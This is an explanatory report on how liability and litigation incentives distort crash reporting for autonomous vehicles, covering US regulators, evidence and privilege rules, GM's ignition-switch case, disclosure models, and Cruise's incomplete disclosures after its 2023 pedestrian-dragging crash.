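# How litigation incentives distort the incident record from deployed autonomous systems

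## What the incident record is and who writes it

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does the whole task of driving a vehicle, at least under some conditions. When a vehicle running one hits somebody, engineers discuss it in chat threads, a lawyer writes a memo, an employee fills in a federal form, and a police officer may write a report. The incident record is everything these people write about the failure, from the first messages to the row that later appears in a public dataset. Most of it comes from the company that runs the vehicle, because the company holds the sensor logs, employs the people who can read them, and, in the United States, also writes the official crash report.

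The organization that writes the incident record knows that the injured person may sue and that its words may be used in court. A litigation incentive is a reason to write something, withhold it or word it a certain way because of its expected effect on a lawsuit for damages. People disagree about how strongly such incentives shape what the public learns, and in which direction.

### Levels of automation

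SAE International, an engineering society, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Levels 3 to 5 count as automated driving systems (ADS). Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, runs ADS robotaxis that carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Level 2 driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and controls speed, but a human must stay fully engaged in driving.

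Whether a car is Level 2 or driverless affects who can be blamed for a crash and who finds out about it. After a Level 2 crash, the company can point to a human driver who had a duty to watch the road, but it can't do so after a driverless crash.

### Three regulators

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, treats the vehicle as a product, looking for safety defects and pressing for recalls. It has no performance test that an ADS must pass before it goes on the road. The 2026 regulatory agenda on the Office of Management and Budget's website lists only a plan to seek public comment on how to assess such vehicles. NHTSA therefore depends on hearing about failures after they happen. In September 2026, it opened an investigation into comma.ai and its driver-assistance software after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three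 people and injured eleven (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*).

NHTSA issued its Standing General Order in 2021 to learn of crashes sooner, and has amended it three times. The order requires named companies to report certain crashes involving driving automation. It currently names 106 companies, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026), which requests a three-year extension of the order.

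The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company may run autonomous vehicles on the state's roads. Until April 2026, its only formal sanctions were suspending or revoking a permit. New rules, summarized in the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), also let it limit a fleet's size, speed or territory. In November it barred Waymo from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard", according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026). CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the ban followed incidents in which robotaxis drove through construction zones.

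To carry passengers, a company needs both a DMV permit and a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger carriers. CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposed decision from September 2026, sets out how the two agencies divide authority. The CPUC focuses on passengers' safety and their treatment as customers.

None of these bodies compensates the injured person. Civil courts do that, although the DMV requires each company to prove it could pay a judgment.

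### One crash in six steps

Suppose a driverless taxi in San Francisco turns across a bike lane and knocks down a cyclist, who goes to hospital. The record of that crash passes through six steps: the event and its sensor logs, the company's discovery of it, the internal inquiry, the report to regulators, publication, and entry into a dataset.

The incident record starts with the vehicle's logs, and engineers decide what those will contain long before a crash. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a recorder to store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision in a read-only format, and requires the company to keep the data for three years. The required window ends at the impact, so data showing whether the vehicle then stopped, reversed or rolled on survives only if the company's own systems saved it.

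Next, somebody at the company has to learn of the crash. For a robotaxi fleet this can take moments, because the cars transmit data continuously. A Level 2 car usually belongs to a private owner and may transmit little or nothing. The manufacturer may hear of the crash weeks later through a complaint or a claim, or never, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's guide to the order and its data. An owner who never mentions that the system was on can therefore keep the crash out of the federal data. Failures that don't cause a crash are even easier to miss. The DMV knew of robotaxis stuck in traffic only from social media and news reports, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators.

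Then the company investigates. Engineers replay the logs and argue about the cause, managers ask whether to ground the fleet, and lawyers join early because a company that expects a lawsuit must preserve the evidence. This step produces the richest material in the record, and the company controls nearly all of it, including who investigates, how thoroughly, and whether they write down their conclusions. The Standing General Order does not require a company to gather more details once it has reported what it knows. Information can be lost at this stage even if nobody destroys a document, for example when two people discuss it by phone instead of in writing.

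The report to NHTSA is a form with fixed fields and one free-text field, the narrative, in which the company describes what happened. If a crash sends a cyclist to hospital, the company must report it within five days of learning of it. The full reporting criteria are more complicated, and many crashes do not meet them. NHTSA estimates that each report takes about two hours of staff time: one hour for an engineer and twenty minutes each for an engineering manager, a computer systems manager and a lawyer. The lawyer's share is only a costing estimate, but its inclusion shows that the agency considers legal review a routine part of reporting.

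The company must file even if it has not verified the facts or disputes them, so early reports often have gaps. Later updates could fill them, but NHTSA assumes that companies will update only 4 percent of the five-day reports on ADS crashes and 9 percent of those on Level 2 crashes. For most crashes, then, the record remains what the company wrote in the first days. The agency also notes that most companies contact it directly after a particularly noteworthy crash. NHTSA may learn a good deal from those conversations, but they are not part of the crash data.

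Because the taxi was on its way to a passenger, the company must also send copies to California. The DMV's new rules require the full federal report. The CPUC's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) requires unredacted copies for crashes in passenger service.

The public sees less of each report than regulators do. NHTSA plans to release the reports monthly as spreadsheets. It removes personal details, cuts the date down to month and year, and withholds whatever the company has claimed as confidential business information, meaning material whose disclosure would help competitors. Companies can make that claim for three fields: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was operating within the conditions its designers intended, and the narrative. These are close to the three things an outsider would most want to know. Hill and Parkinson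 (2026) ran into this problem in November 2026, in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, when they identified three more deaths in the federal filings and had to ask how much redacted records can tell the public.

More information is lost when a researcher turns the files into a dataset, for reasons unrelated to secrecy. One crash can produce several reports, from successive updates or from two companies, and the researcher has to match them. NHTSA's own charts omit reports that list the type of automation as unknown and refer the reader to the narrative. If the company has also claimed the narrative as confidential, an outsider has no other way to find the type. The form changed in June 2025, so the data do not form a continuous series. The federal files also omit exposure (the amount of driving), so researchers can use them to count crashes but not to calculate crash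 rates.

According to the California State Assembly briefing, autonomous vehicle companies reported 927 crashes to NHTSA in the twelve months before June 2026. In its paperwork estimate from the same spring, NHTSA assumed 5,425 ADS crash reports a year. That forecast is almost six times the count, so a reader's idea of the size of the problem would depend heavily on which figure they used.

### From claim to trial

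Meanwhile, the cyclist may want compensation. The cyclist usually starts with a claim, which is a letter to the company or its insurer that describes the injury and asks for money. Many disputes end there, with a payment and a signed release. If this one does not, the cyclist files a complaint in court. The complaint is public, but it contains allegations without proof, and the cyclist's lawyers may know little more about the software at this point than the public does.

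Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit at which each side can compel the other to hand over documents, answer written questions and give sworn testimony. For the first time someone outside the company, with a strong interest in finding fault, can demand the chat threads, the logs and the drafts of the NHTSA report. Privilege still lets each side withhold certain communications with its lawyers and documents prepared for litigation. A judge can also issue a protective order restricting who may see the material that is handed over, so the cyclist's lawyers may read a damning email that researchers never see.

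After discovery, the judge may decide the case from the written filings. Otherwise it goes to trial in open court, where witnesses testify and exhibits generally become public. Few American civil suits reach trial. The parties can settle at any point, often on terms that forbid them to discuss the matter. California's CPUC collects a little information about settlements by asking robotaxi operators whether they paid the people involved in each incident they report and how much, if they know.

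A company writes its crash report within days, before it knows whether anyone will sue. An injured adult in California generally has two years to file a lawsuit, and discovery comes after filing. Whoever drafts the narrative is therefore writing for a plaintiff's lawyer who may not read it for years, if ever.

### Four reasons to say little

Among a company's motives for staying silent about an incident, only the fear of paying civil damages counts as a litigation incentive. It needs to be distinguished from three other motives.

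Regulators and prosecutors can do a company more harm than most plaintiffs. As of the end of 2024, NHTSA can seek up to $27,874 per violation per day for breaches of its order, to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. Lying to a federal agency is a crime. The California DMV can suspend a permit over misleading information in any submission, which may be the gravest threat to an operator with one large market. Companies also often need something from the regulator they report to. Waymo had a request before the CPUC (2026) from late January until mid-August of that year, and a bad incident during that time could have complicated the decision.

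Bad press is a separate worry for an industry that the public does not much trust. A 2026 poll by the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which the Assembly briefing cites, found that 81 percent of Americans were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars. Competitors might also learn from a detailed account of where a system fails and which software version fixed it.

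Suppose the narrative on the San Francisco crash says that a cyclist and the vehicle "made contact" during a turn, but omits that the software had misjudged the cyclist's speed. The omission would help the defense in a lawsuit, but it would also give NHTSA less reason to call, give reporters no story and keep information from rivals. Or the engineers may not have found the error by the fifth day. The text alone doesn't show which of these explains the omission, so attributing it to fear of lawsuits would be a guess.

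Motive therefore has to be shown with evidence. The most direct evidence is a message in which someone asks for a change and gives the reason. Comparing what different readers received also helps. If NHTSA got the full narrative and the public got a blank, the company was not hiding the facts from NHTSA, but it may have been hiding them from plaintiffs, journalists or competitors. Sometimes there is a documented reason other than litigation. California used to collect reports of disengagements, in which a test driver or the system itself switched the automation off. The DMV has now replaced them, partly with reports of system failures. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, stakeholders wanted the narrower measure to avoid burdensome overreporting of routine events. The change removes information and may suit defense lawyers, but nothing in that document suggests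 that lawsuits were a motive.

### Two views of what lawsuits do

One view is that liability suppresses safety information. If every candid statement could be used as evidence in court, sensible companies will write fewer of them, have lawyers handle their investigations and pay injured people to keep quiet. Engineers elsewhere then never learn of failures they might have prevented. Supporters of this view tend to favor legal protection for people who report incidents, like that in aviation.

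The opposing view is that liability forces companies to disclose information. Left to itself, a company will publish what flatters it, and a regulator with thousands of reports cannot investigate each one closely. NHTSA expects to spend about fifteen minutes each on three quarters of them. A plaintiff's lawyer with a financial stake in a single case can spend years on it. The history of the federal data gives this view some support. Under NHTSA's older early-warning rules, a manufacturer did not have to report even a death unless someone had already made a claim or alleged a defect, so the official record of those crashes depended on a complaint.

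The two views conflict less than their advocates usually suggest, because they concern different moments. Fear of a lawsuit affects what people write, while discovery can later force them to disclose what they wrote anyway. If the first view is right, people should file more reports, and franker ones, where the law shields those reports. The second view implies that court files will contain important facts missing from regulators' data. Both could be true, in which case the question is how large each effect is and at which of the six steps it occurs.

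## Why a company's own words can cost it a lawsuit

An hour after the San Francisco collision, an engineer at the robotaxi company types into a chat thread that the software misjudged the cyclist's speed. American rules of evidence and privilege determine how much that sentence can cost the company. Many corporate writing habits come from these rules, which companies' lawyers know well.

### What a jury may hear

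Courts normally exclude hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement offered to prove what it asserts. The opposing party's own statements are a large exception. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 801(d)(2), a plaintiff can use a company's statements against it, including an employee's statement "on a matter within the scope of that relationship and while it existed" (*Rule 801. Definitions That Apply to This Article; Exclusions from Hearsay*). The engineer's message and the narrative in the NHTSA form both qualify.

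The textbook chapter *§ 32.09 Agent Admissions* gives the example of a truck driver who hits a car and says he should not have been drinking. Many courts once refused to admit that statement against the trucking company because the driver had no authority to make damaging admissions on its behalf. The federal rule no longer requires that authority. California's state courts still apply a rule closer to the old one, so the engineer's message might face an objection there that would fail in federal court. But the next person the software injures could offer the same message for a different purpose, to show that the company knew of the fault.

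This exception lets a party introduce its opponent's statements but not its own, as a teaching text from Indiana University explains. If the engineer had written that the software behaved perfectly, the company would need another legal basis for showing the message to a jury.

Suppose the company then changes the software. Under Rule 407 (U.S. House of Representatives edition), a plaintiff can't use measures "that would have made an earlier injury or harm less likely to occur" to prove negligence, culpable conduct, a defect or the need for a warning. According to the drafting committee's notes, reproduced by the study site Crushendo, a repair is not really an admission, since people also fix things after accidents that were nobody's fault. The committee also wanted to avoid discouraging repairs. The rule also covers discipline and retraining. The law firm Goldberg Segalla (2021) warns that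 evidence of such steps could decide a case by itself if a jury heard it.

The analysis that led to the repair gets much less protection. Courts generally don't treat a post-accident review or study as a remedial measure, according to the textbook chapter *§ 13.03 "Remedial Measures" Defined*. The Fifth Circuit's *Brazos River Authority v. GE Ionics, Inc.* (2006) is a leading appeals decision on this. The company may therefore be able to keep the jury from hearing that it patched the speed estimator, but not from hearing the memo that explains why the patch was needed.

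States differ on what they exclude. Massachusetts courts also exclude the results of a defendant's own accident investigation. Texas is tougher on manufacturers than the federal courts are, because under *Rule 407 Texas Rules of Evidence* a written notice to a purchaser about a defect can help prove the defect existed. Even where a court excludes a repair as proof of fault, the plaintiff may be able to use it for another purpose, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the company disputes that. The evidence deskbook *§407 Subsequent Remedial Measures* (2021) adds punitive damages to the permitted uses. Rule 407 governs only what a jury hears, so the company may still have to hand everything over in discovery.

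Under the federal rules, a plaintiff can't use an offer to pay hospital bills, or a statement made in settlement talks, to prove liability. No equivalent rule protects an honest internal account of what went wrong. A few courts have recognized a privilege for "self-critical analysis", but most have declined to.

### What lawyers can keep out

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. The leading case for companies is *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). Upjohn's general counsel had sent managers a questionnaire about suspected payments to foreign officials, and the Internal Revenue Service wanted the answers. The Supreme Court held that the privilege could cover what employees told company lawyers, even if those employees were not senior executives. The privilege did not cover the underlying facts, and the agency could still question the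 same people.

Work-product protection covers material prepared because of expected litigation. It comes from *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947). After a tugboat sank, the owners' lawyer interviewed the surviving crew, and the Supreme Court refused to make him give his notes to the lawyer for a dead crewman's family. An opponent can sometimes obtain factual work product by showing a substantial need and no reasonable alternative, but a lawyer's own opinions are much harder to get.

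Both protections depend on why someone created the document. If engineers would have written an analysis anyway to fix the car, copying a lawyer doesn't make it privileged. It may still delay the other side's access, because they have to spot the document on a list of withheld documents and persuade a judge to examine it. This gives staff a reason to copy lawyers on messages that ask for no legal advice. Privilege labels also came up in the case of Cruise, the robotaxi company whose car dragged a pedestrian in 2023.

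A company can more reliably keep internal material from plaintiffs by having lawyers run the whole inquiry. When General Motors (GM) had to explain why it had taken years to recall cars with a faulty ignition switch, its chief executive and board hired Anton Valukas, the chairman of its outside law firm. GM released his 325-page report (Insurance Journal, 2014) but not the interview material behind it. Courthouse News reported that a federal judge, Jesse Furman, let GM withhold that material from plaintiffs. They could question the witnesses themselves, and GM had to give them a list of names. Furman quoted a line from *Hickman* that lawyers should not work "on wits borrowed from the adversary".

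This secrecy makes an inquiry less useful for safety, because a privileged analysis has to stay within a small group. A company that shows it to a regulator usually loses the privilege against everyone else.

After a crash that puts a cyclist in hospital, the company's duty to preserve evidence begins immediately. If the company loses electronic messages it should have kept, Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) allows a judge to order steps to repair the harm to the plaintiff. If the company meant to deprive the plaintiff of the messages, the judge can tell the jury to presume they were unfavorable to the company, or even enter judgment for the plaintiff. But a company generally has no duty to create evidence for its opponent, so making a phone call instead of sending a message is usually safe. The duty to preserve therefore encourages people to be careful before they write anything, and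 to brief one another orally.

Punitive damages make it especially costly to record what people knew. Ordinary damages compensate the victim for the injury and do not rise because a manager knew of the danger, but punitive damages depend heavily on that knowledge. In California, a plaintiff must show malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, and must connect it to an officer, director or managing agent of the company. An email warning a vice president is much more useful to a plaintiff than the same warning sent between two junior engineers, so a cautious company has a reason to keep bad news from the people who could act on it.

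### General Motors' list of words

The GM affair is unusually good evidence of how these pressures affect writing. The faulty switch turned too easily. If a heavy key ring or a driver's knee moved it out of the "run" position, the engine could stall and the airbags might not deploy. GM recalled about 2.2 million cars in the United States in early 2014. Automotive Fleet's *GM Resolves NHTSA Oversight* (2017) reports 124 deaths and 275 injuries linked to the switches.

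In January 2008, GM held a training session for engineers who worked on interior trim. NHTSA obtained the slides and attached them to its *Consent Order* (2014), which settled its case over GM's late recall. Most of the slides cover earlier problems, such as floor mats that could restrict the accelerator pedal, but twelve are about how to write.

Staff were to "write smart" and avoid judgmental adjectives and speculation. One slide lists about seventy words and phrases to avoid. The list includes colorful phrases such as "Kevorkianesque" and "rolling sarcophagus", but also basic vocabulary of safety engineering, such as "defect", "dangerous", "failure" and "safety". The next slide replaces "problem" with "issue, condition, matter" and "defect" with "does not perform to design".

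Some of this is good advice, and an investigator would want the same details. The slides recommend recording that a crack was 25 millimeters long, or that a flame grew to 100 millimeters in 15 seconds and then went out. They also recommend a driver's report that the wipers ran for a few seconds and then quit for several minutes, rather than one that calls a fault "scary for the customer". But replacing "safety" with "has potential safety implications" weakens the warning without adding any measurement.

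The slides also offer some direct evidence of motive. The comments that GM considered unhelpful include "This is a lawsuit waiting to happen". Another slide describes a 1999 memo by a manager in DaimlerChrysler's vehicle safety office, which a plaintiff's lawyers had used at trial. NHTSA wanted a survey to find out why parked vehicles were slipping into reverse. The manager listed as a "significant risk" that the survey might give "product liability credence to a hypothesis we have long ignored". The manager treated the survey's effect on lawsuits as a reason not to find out the cause, and writing that down gave the plaintiff another piece of evidence.

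GM had other motives besides fear of lawsuits. On one slide, it told staff to imagine their words in a major newspaper or on television, which shows concern about press coverage. "Defect" and "safety" also matter to regulators, because a manufacturer that decides a defect is related to safety has five working days to notify NHTSA. CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014) points to "stall" as another sensitive word. According to Valukas, the employee who drafted a bulletin for dealers avoided it because it might suggest that the cars needed a recall. The word could also have helped a plaintiff, but the employee's stated reason was the recall.

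Several employees told Valukas that they took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want any. Valukas found no document containing such an instruction, no lawyer admitted giving it, and no witness could name a lawyer who had. Many committee meetings left no clear record of who attended or what they decided.

It is hard to tell how much the training contributed to the delay. Friedman, then NHTSA's acting head, said in *GM Consent Order Press Conference* (2014) that it discouraged words engineers need when they warn their superiors. He claimed only that it "could have compounded" GM's other problems, which seems about right. CNNMoney reported that Valukas had found a more basic failure, which was that for years engineers did not understand how the position of the switch affected the airbags. The training also did not stop everyone from writing plainly.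 Friedman noted that in September 2012 a GM engineer explained in an email that a driver's knee could turn off the ignition and that the airbags would then not deploy.

GM still did not tell NHTSA for well over a year. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney of the Southern District of New York Announces Criminal Charges*, a 2015 press release, describes how some staff kept the investigation "offline", outside the normal recall process, until GM was ready to explain and handle the problem. Prosecutors charged the company with concealing the defect from the spring of 2012 to February 2014. They agreed to defer the case for three years, and GM admitted failing to disclose the defect.

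The consent order requires GM to disavow training statements that dilute "the safety message". Most of GM's duties under the order ended after three years, but this one has no end date.

### A model of the choice

A simple model helps to separate the decision to investigate from the decision to report. Suppose the robotaxi company is considering whether to have its engineers write a candid analysis of the cyclist's crash. Let *B* be the safety benefit of the analysis to the company, *q* the chance that the document reaches a plaintiff, and *D* the damages it would add if it did. The company commissions the analysis if

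*B* > *q* × *D*.

When it fills in the mandatory crash report, it may also be tempted to leave out a fact it already knows. Let *L* be the liability this would save, *p* the chance that the regulator detects the omission, and *F* the penalty. The company omits the fact if

*L* > *p* × *F*.

*L* is often smaller than it first appears, because the cyclist's lawyers may find the same fact in the vehicle's logs.

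Suppose, using invented numbers, that the analysis is worth $2 million to the company but has a 30 percent chance of reaching a plaintiff, which would add $10 million in damages. Its expected legal cost is $3 million, more than it is worth, so nobody writes it. Suppose also that omitting the fact from the report would save $4 million in liability, with a 20 percent chance of detection and a $10 million penalty if detected. The expected penalty is $2 million, less than the savings, so the company leaves the fact out. The table changes one part of the example at a time, also using invented numbers.

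| Change | Comparison | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers run the analysis under privilege, and *q* falls to 10 percent | $2 million benefit against $1 million cost | Writes the analysis |
| Privilege also keeps most engineers from reading it, and *B* falls to $0.8 million | $0.8 million benefit against $1 million cost | Does not write it |
| The penalty for omission rises to $25 million | $4 million saved against $5 million expected penalty | Reports the fact |
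| A safe harbor limits the use of the report in court, and *L* falls to $1 million | $1 million saved against $2 million expected penalty | Reports the fact |

To get the company to write the analysis, the safe harbor would have to cover internal work as well as reports, which would reduce *q* or *D*. The larger fine would not be enough. *B* also understates the analysis's value to the public, because it includes only what a prevented crash would have cost the company, so the company may reject an analysis that would be well worth having.

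The model assumes that people calculate the risk before deciding what to write down. The GM employees who took no notes were acting on a rumor, not estimating *q*. An employee may also worry more about having their own name on the memo than about the company's damages.

### When disclosure rules discourage testing

A strict duty to report can also give a company a reason to know less, because it must disclose whatever it knows. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) model this in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. Each firm sells a different product and can pay to learn its expected harm, *h*, which is unknown at first. Buyers can't see whether the firm has done so, and they buy less if they expect more harm.

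Under mandatory disclosure, a firm that tests must publish the result, good or bad. If it publishes nothing, buyers conclude that it did not test and assume the average harm. Writing π for profit and E for an average, the value of testing to the firm is

E[π(*h*)] − π(E[*h*]).

Under voluntary disclosure, the firm publishes good news and hides bad news. Buyers become suspicious of silence, but they can't distinguish a firm that is hiding something from one that never tested, so firms with bad results can hide among the ignorant. If *m* is the harm that buyers expect from a silent firm, testing is worth

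E[max(π(*h*) − π(*m*), 0)].

Testing is always worth more to a firm under voluntary disclosure than under mandatory disclosure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a product is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and earns 10 if buyers know it is safe and 2 if they know it is dangerous. Under mandatory disclosure, an untested product earns 5.5 and a tested one earns 6 on average, so testing is worth 0.5. Under voluntary disclosure, buyers are suspicious of silent firms, which earn only 5 as a result. A firm that tests earns 10 if it can report that the product is safe and 5 if it finds danger and stays silent. That averages 7.5, so testing is worth 2.5. More firms will therefore pay to test, and buyers will learn of more safe products but no dangerous ones. Polinsky and Shavell prove that either regime can be better for society overall.

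Adding liability to the model does not change the results under negligence, where a firm pays only if it took too little care, because every firm in the model takes enough care to avoid paying. Under strict liability, a firm pays for all the harm its product causes. Buyers expect full compensation, so they no longer care about the risk, and it makes no difference whether disclosure is mandatory. The firm still has a reason to test, because it uses the result to set a price that covers its expected liability.

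The argument supports the idea that reporting duties can discourage investigation, but it applies only partly to crash reports. The firms in the model worry about losing sales, whereas the cyclist hit in San Francisco was not a customer and had no choice of robotaxi. More importantly, the model leaves out *q* × *D*, because a document never increases damages in it. Polinsky and Shavell also say that their negligence rule concerns how a firm makes its product and does not cover negligence in a duty to disclose.

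They point out that mandatory disclosure would not have this drawback if the government could perfectly control how much firms find out. California's crash recorder requirement is a small step in that direction. A company can't avoid having the data, although it can still decide not to study them.

### The cost of being caught

People who think that liability brings facts out have a reply to all this. A company that hides a danger risks paying much more if a plaintiff finds out, because the concealment itself can justify punitive damages. In the model, this adds a term to the cost of an omission. If *r* is the chance that a plaintiff exposes it and *C* the extra damages that follow, the company omits the fact only if

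*L* > *p* × *F* + *r* × *C*.

In the invented example, a 25 percent chance of an extra $12 million adds $3 million to the $2 million expected penalty. The total is now $5 million, which exceeds the $4 million saved, so the company reports the fact.

GM's experience shows that this term can be large. In the summer of 2013, its lawyers received an outside evaluation warning of punitive damages, because a plaintiff could argue that GM had done essentially nothing about the problem for nine years. Concealment also increased what GM paid the government. It paid NHTSA a civil penalty of $35 million for the late notice, the legal maximum at the time, or about $16 per recalled car. It forfeited $900 million, or about $410 per car, under its agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice. GM had earlier rejected a change to the key that would have cost less than a dollar.

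The threat works only if the company expects someone to find out. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, NHTSA reviewed data on airbag failures in the Chevrolet Cobalt in 2007 and 2010, and both times decided it had too little evidence to open a formal investigation. A lawsuit by the family of a woman who died in a Cobalt exposed the cause. The family's investigator took apart two ignition switches and compared them, which GM had not done in more than seven years of looking into the airbag failures.

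By then GM's legal department had been handling such lawsuits for years. The most serious charge in the Valukas report, according to ACC Docket, a magazine for in-house lawyers, is that GM's lawyers failed to identify and report the trend in those cases. The magazine also raises the question of whether the charge is fair. If it is, evidence from the lawsuits had been accumulating inside the company long before anyone used it to fix the cars.

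## What Cruise told regulators after its car dragged a pedestrian

Nine years after the ignition switch recall, General Motors (GM) had another disclosure failure, this time at its subsidiary Cruise. GM owned about 79 percent of Cruise, which had run driverless taxis in San Francisco since 2021. On the night of October 2, 2023, one of them ran over a woman and dragged her about 20 feet. For the next three weeks, Cruise rarely mentioned the dragging unless someone asked about it.

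The fullest account comes from Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that investigated for Cruise and GM. Its lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the CPUC that January. The report includes the kind of internal messages that outsiders normally see only through a lawsuit.

### The crash

At about 9:29 p.m., a woman stepped into a crosswalk at Fifth and Market Streets against the signal and paused there. A Nissan with a human driver hit her at about 22 miles per hour and threw her into the next lane. The driver fled. She landed less than a second before the Cruise car reached her. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, calculated that the car may have been unable to avoid her, and thought that a human driver probably could not have either.

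The car braked to a stop after the collision, but its software set it moving again in less than a tenth of a second. The collision detection system had wrongly placed the woman beside the car instead of in front of it, and the software responded to side impacts by pulling over rather than making an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabeled the lane's edge, so the software did not classify that spot as a place to stop. The car reached 7.7 miles per hour with the woman underneath. It stopped for good only because one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which the software treated as a fault. Exponent noted that an alert human driver would have realized that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

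Another driver had caused the first collision, but Cruise was responsible for the dragging. Anyone preparing to defend a lawsuit would rather talk about that collision than the dragging, and so would anyone facing a regulator or a reporter.

### What staff knew by morning

Cruise opened an online "war room" that night and paged up to 200 employees. Their 14-second video showed the Nissan hitting the woman but ended before the dragging. Early news stories blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan, and correcting those stories soon became the main topic of discussion. One executive wrote that the company was "under siege". Shortly after midnight, communications staff drafted a statement for reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian", which they believed at the time.

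A contractor at the scene had already photographed a trail of blood that showed how far the car had dragged the woman. Someone told him to bring his phone to a Cruise building instead of posting the pictures to the usual Slack channel. He believed the purpose was to protect her privacy, though the instruction could look like an effort to control evidence. The pictures were in Cruise's incident database by 2:23 a.m. A 45-second video from nine cameras that showed the dragging was ready at 2:14 a.m., but nobody received an alert until 6:28 a.m., when the rest of the car's data had finished uploading.

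At 3:45 a.m., Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, worked out from other data that the car had probably moved one or two car lengths with the woman trapped underneath. He posted this to the war room's Slack channel, which then had 77 members. A colleague asked whether she was under the vehicle while it kept moving, and Wood replied, "I believe so". The crisis management team discussed the dragging at 6:00 a.m. and the senior leadership team at 6:45 a.m. Together, the meetings drew 109 people, plus others in five conference rooms.

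The senior leaders then decided not to correct the company's public statement. One employee told Quinn Emanuel that they expected to lose credibility if they edited it. Another wrote at the time that they were leaning towards not sharing more "unless we're backed into a corner". Communications staff kept giving reporters the "complete stop" line well into the afternoon, although senior members of the team now knew it was false. CNBC and ABC News published versions of it. On October 5, a Forbes reporter asked Cruise whether the car had dragged the woman. Cruise chose not to answer, to avoid another round of coverage. Forbes ran the story the next day, apparently the first public report of the dragging.

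### Briefings over a bad connection

On October 3, Wood presented the crash to government officials in four online meetings. Cruise's usual practice was to play the video and wait for questions. Several employees told Quinn Emanuel that the video "speaks for itself". Wood was working from home, and his internet connection kept failing.

The first meeting was with the San Francisco mayor's transportation adviser, at either 9:05 or 10:05 a.m. (Quinn Emanuel gives both times). A Cruise vice president recalled that the adviser noticed the car move a second time, but neither side raised the dragging.

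Cruise's meeting with NHTSA began at 10:30 a.m. While the team prepared, Cruise's deputy general counsel, Alicia Fenrick, called the car's second movement the "Biggest issue candidly", according to a colleague's notes. The team drafted an answer in case NHTSA asked about it. During the meeting, the video froze or went blank, and at one point Wood paused it at the impact to take questions and did not restart it. No one from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Afterward, someone wrote "Not discussed" beside the question about the car's movement in the talking points.

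Quinn Emanuel describes a team that wrongly waited for regulators to ask, but NHTSA had already sent an email that morning requesting information on how the car had moved "leading to the incident and following impact". A complete answer would have included the dragging, whether or not the video played.

Andrew Rubenstein, another company lawyer, wrote after the meeting that the video had cut out before the car moved again. He expected NHTSA to have questions once Cruise sent the complete video. Cruise sent it at 1:40 p.m., and a regulator later told the company that the agency had learned of the dragging from it. KTVU's *Cruise fined $1.5M for not fully reporting crashes involving AV robotaxis* gives the same account from NHTSA.

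The California DMV and the state highway patrol joined a briefing at 11:30 a.m., and accounts differ on what they saw. The DMV maintained that the footage ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees who attended said that Wood had played the 45-second version, though one agreed with the DMV. A forensic examination of Wood's computer did not settle which was right. When Cruise staff showed the DMV a different video ten days later, an official reportedly objected that it was not the one they had seen and asked for "the 9 camera view", which suggests that Wood had at least started the right file. Some Cruise employees said that officials had looked away in shock. In any case, nobody told the DMV about the dragging. Another employee heard secondhand that someone from the meeting had said "we dodged a bullet".

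The CPUC received only a phone call. The Cruise employee who made it said that he had offered to show the video and that the CPUC's analyst had declined. The analyst denied this in a sworn declaration. Two of Cruise's internal messages support the employee's account, including one written on October 10, before the two sides were in dispute.

At 3:30 p.m., Wood briefed the city's police, fire and transit agencies, and this time the connection held. An official asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it, and Cruise said yes. The group watched the video as many as six times. Two of the four Cruise employees present had never seen it, and one compared the moment the car started moving again to a "jolt of lightning". The video could show people what had happened if it played properly. The DMV later said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency.

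### Three reports to NHTSA

Cruise also had to report the crash to NHTSA in writing. The version of the Standing General Order then in force required a report within one day and an update on the tenth day. The form called for "a written description of the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details".

A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the first federal safety report on the crash. At 11:30 a.m. on October 3 he sent it to two lawyers, Fenrick and Rubenstein, and to Cruise's communications director. Both lawyers had been at the NHTSA briefing that morning and knew that the car had moved again. Company policy required Fenrick and the communications director to approve the text.

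The reviewers changed the draft's statement that the Nissan collision "launched" the woman in front of the Cruise car to say that it "deflected" her. The new verb is milder, but it describes what the Nissan did, so it did little to protect Cruise. The reviewers also added that the woman had passed "completely" through the Cruise car's lane before the Nissan hit her. That edit would have been more useful in a lawsuit, because it makes it harder to argue that the car should have expected her there. They also deleted a line saying that the crash had caused no damage to the car. Nobody discussed adding the dragging to the narrative. Cruise filed the report at 2:37 p.m., almost an hour after it had sent NHTSA a video that showed the dragging.

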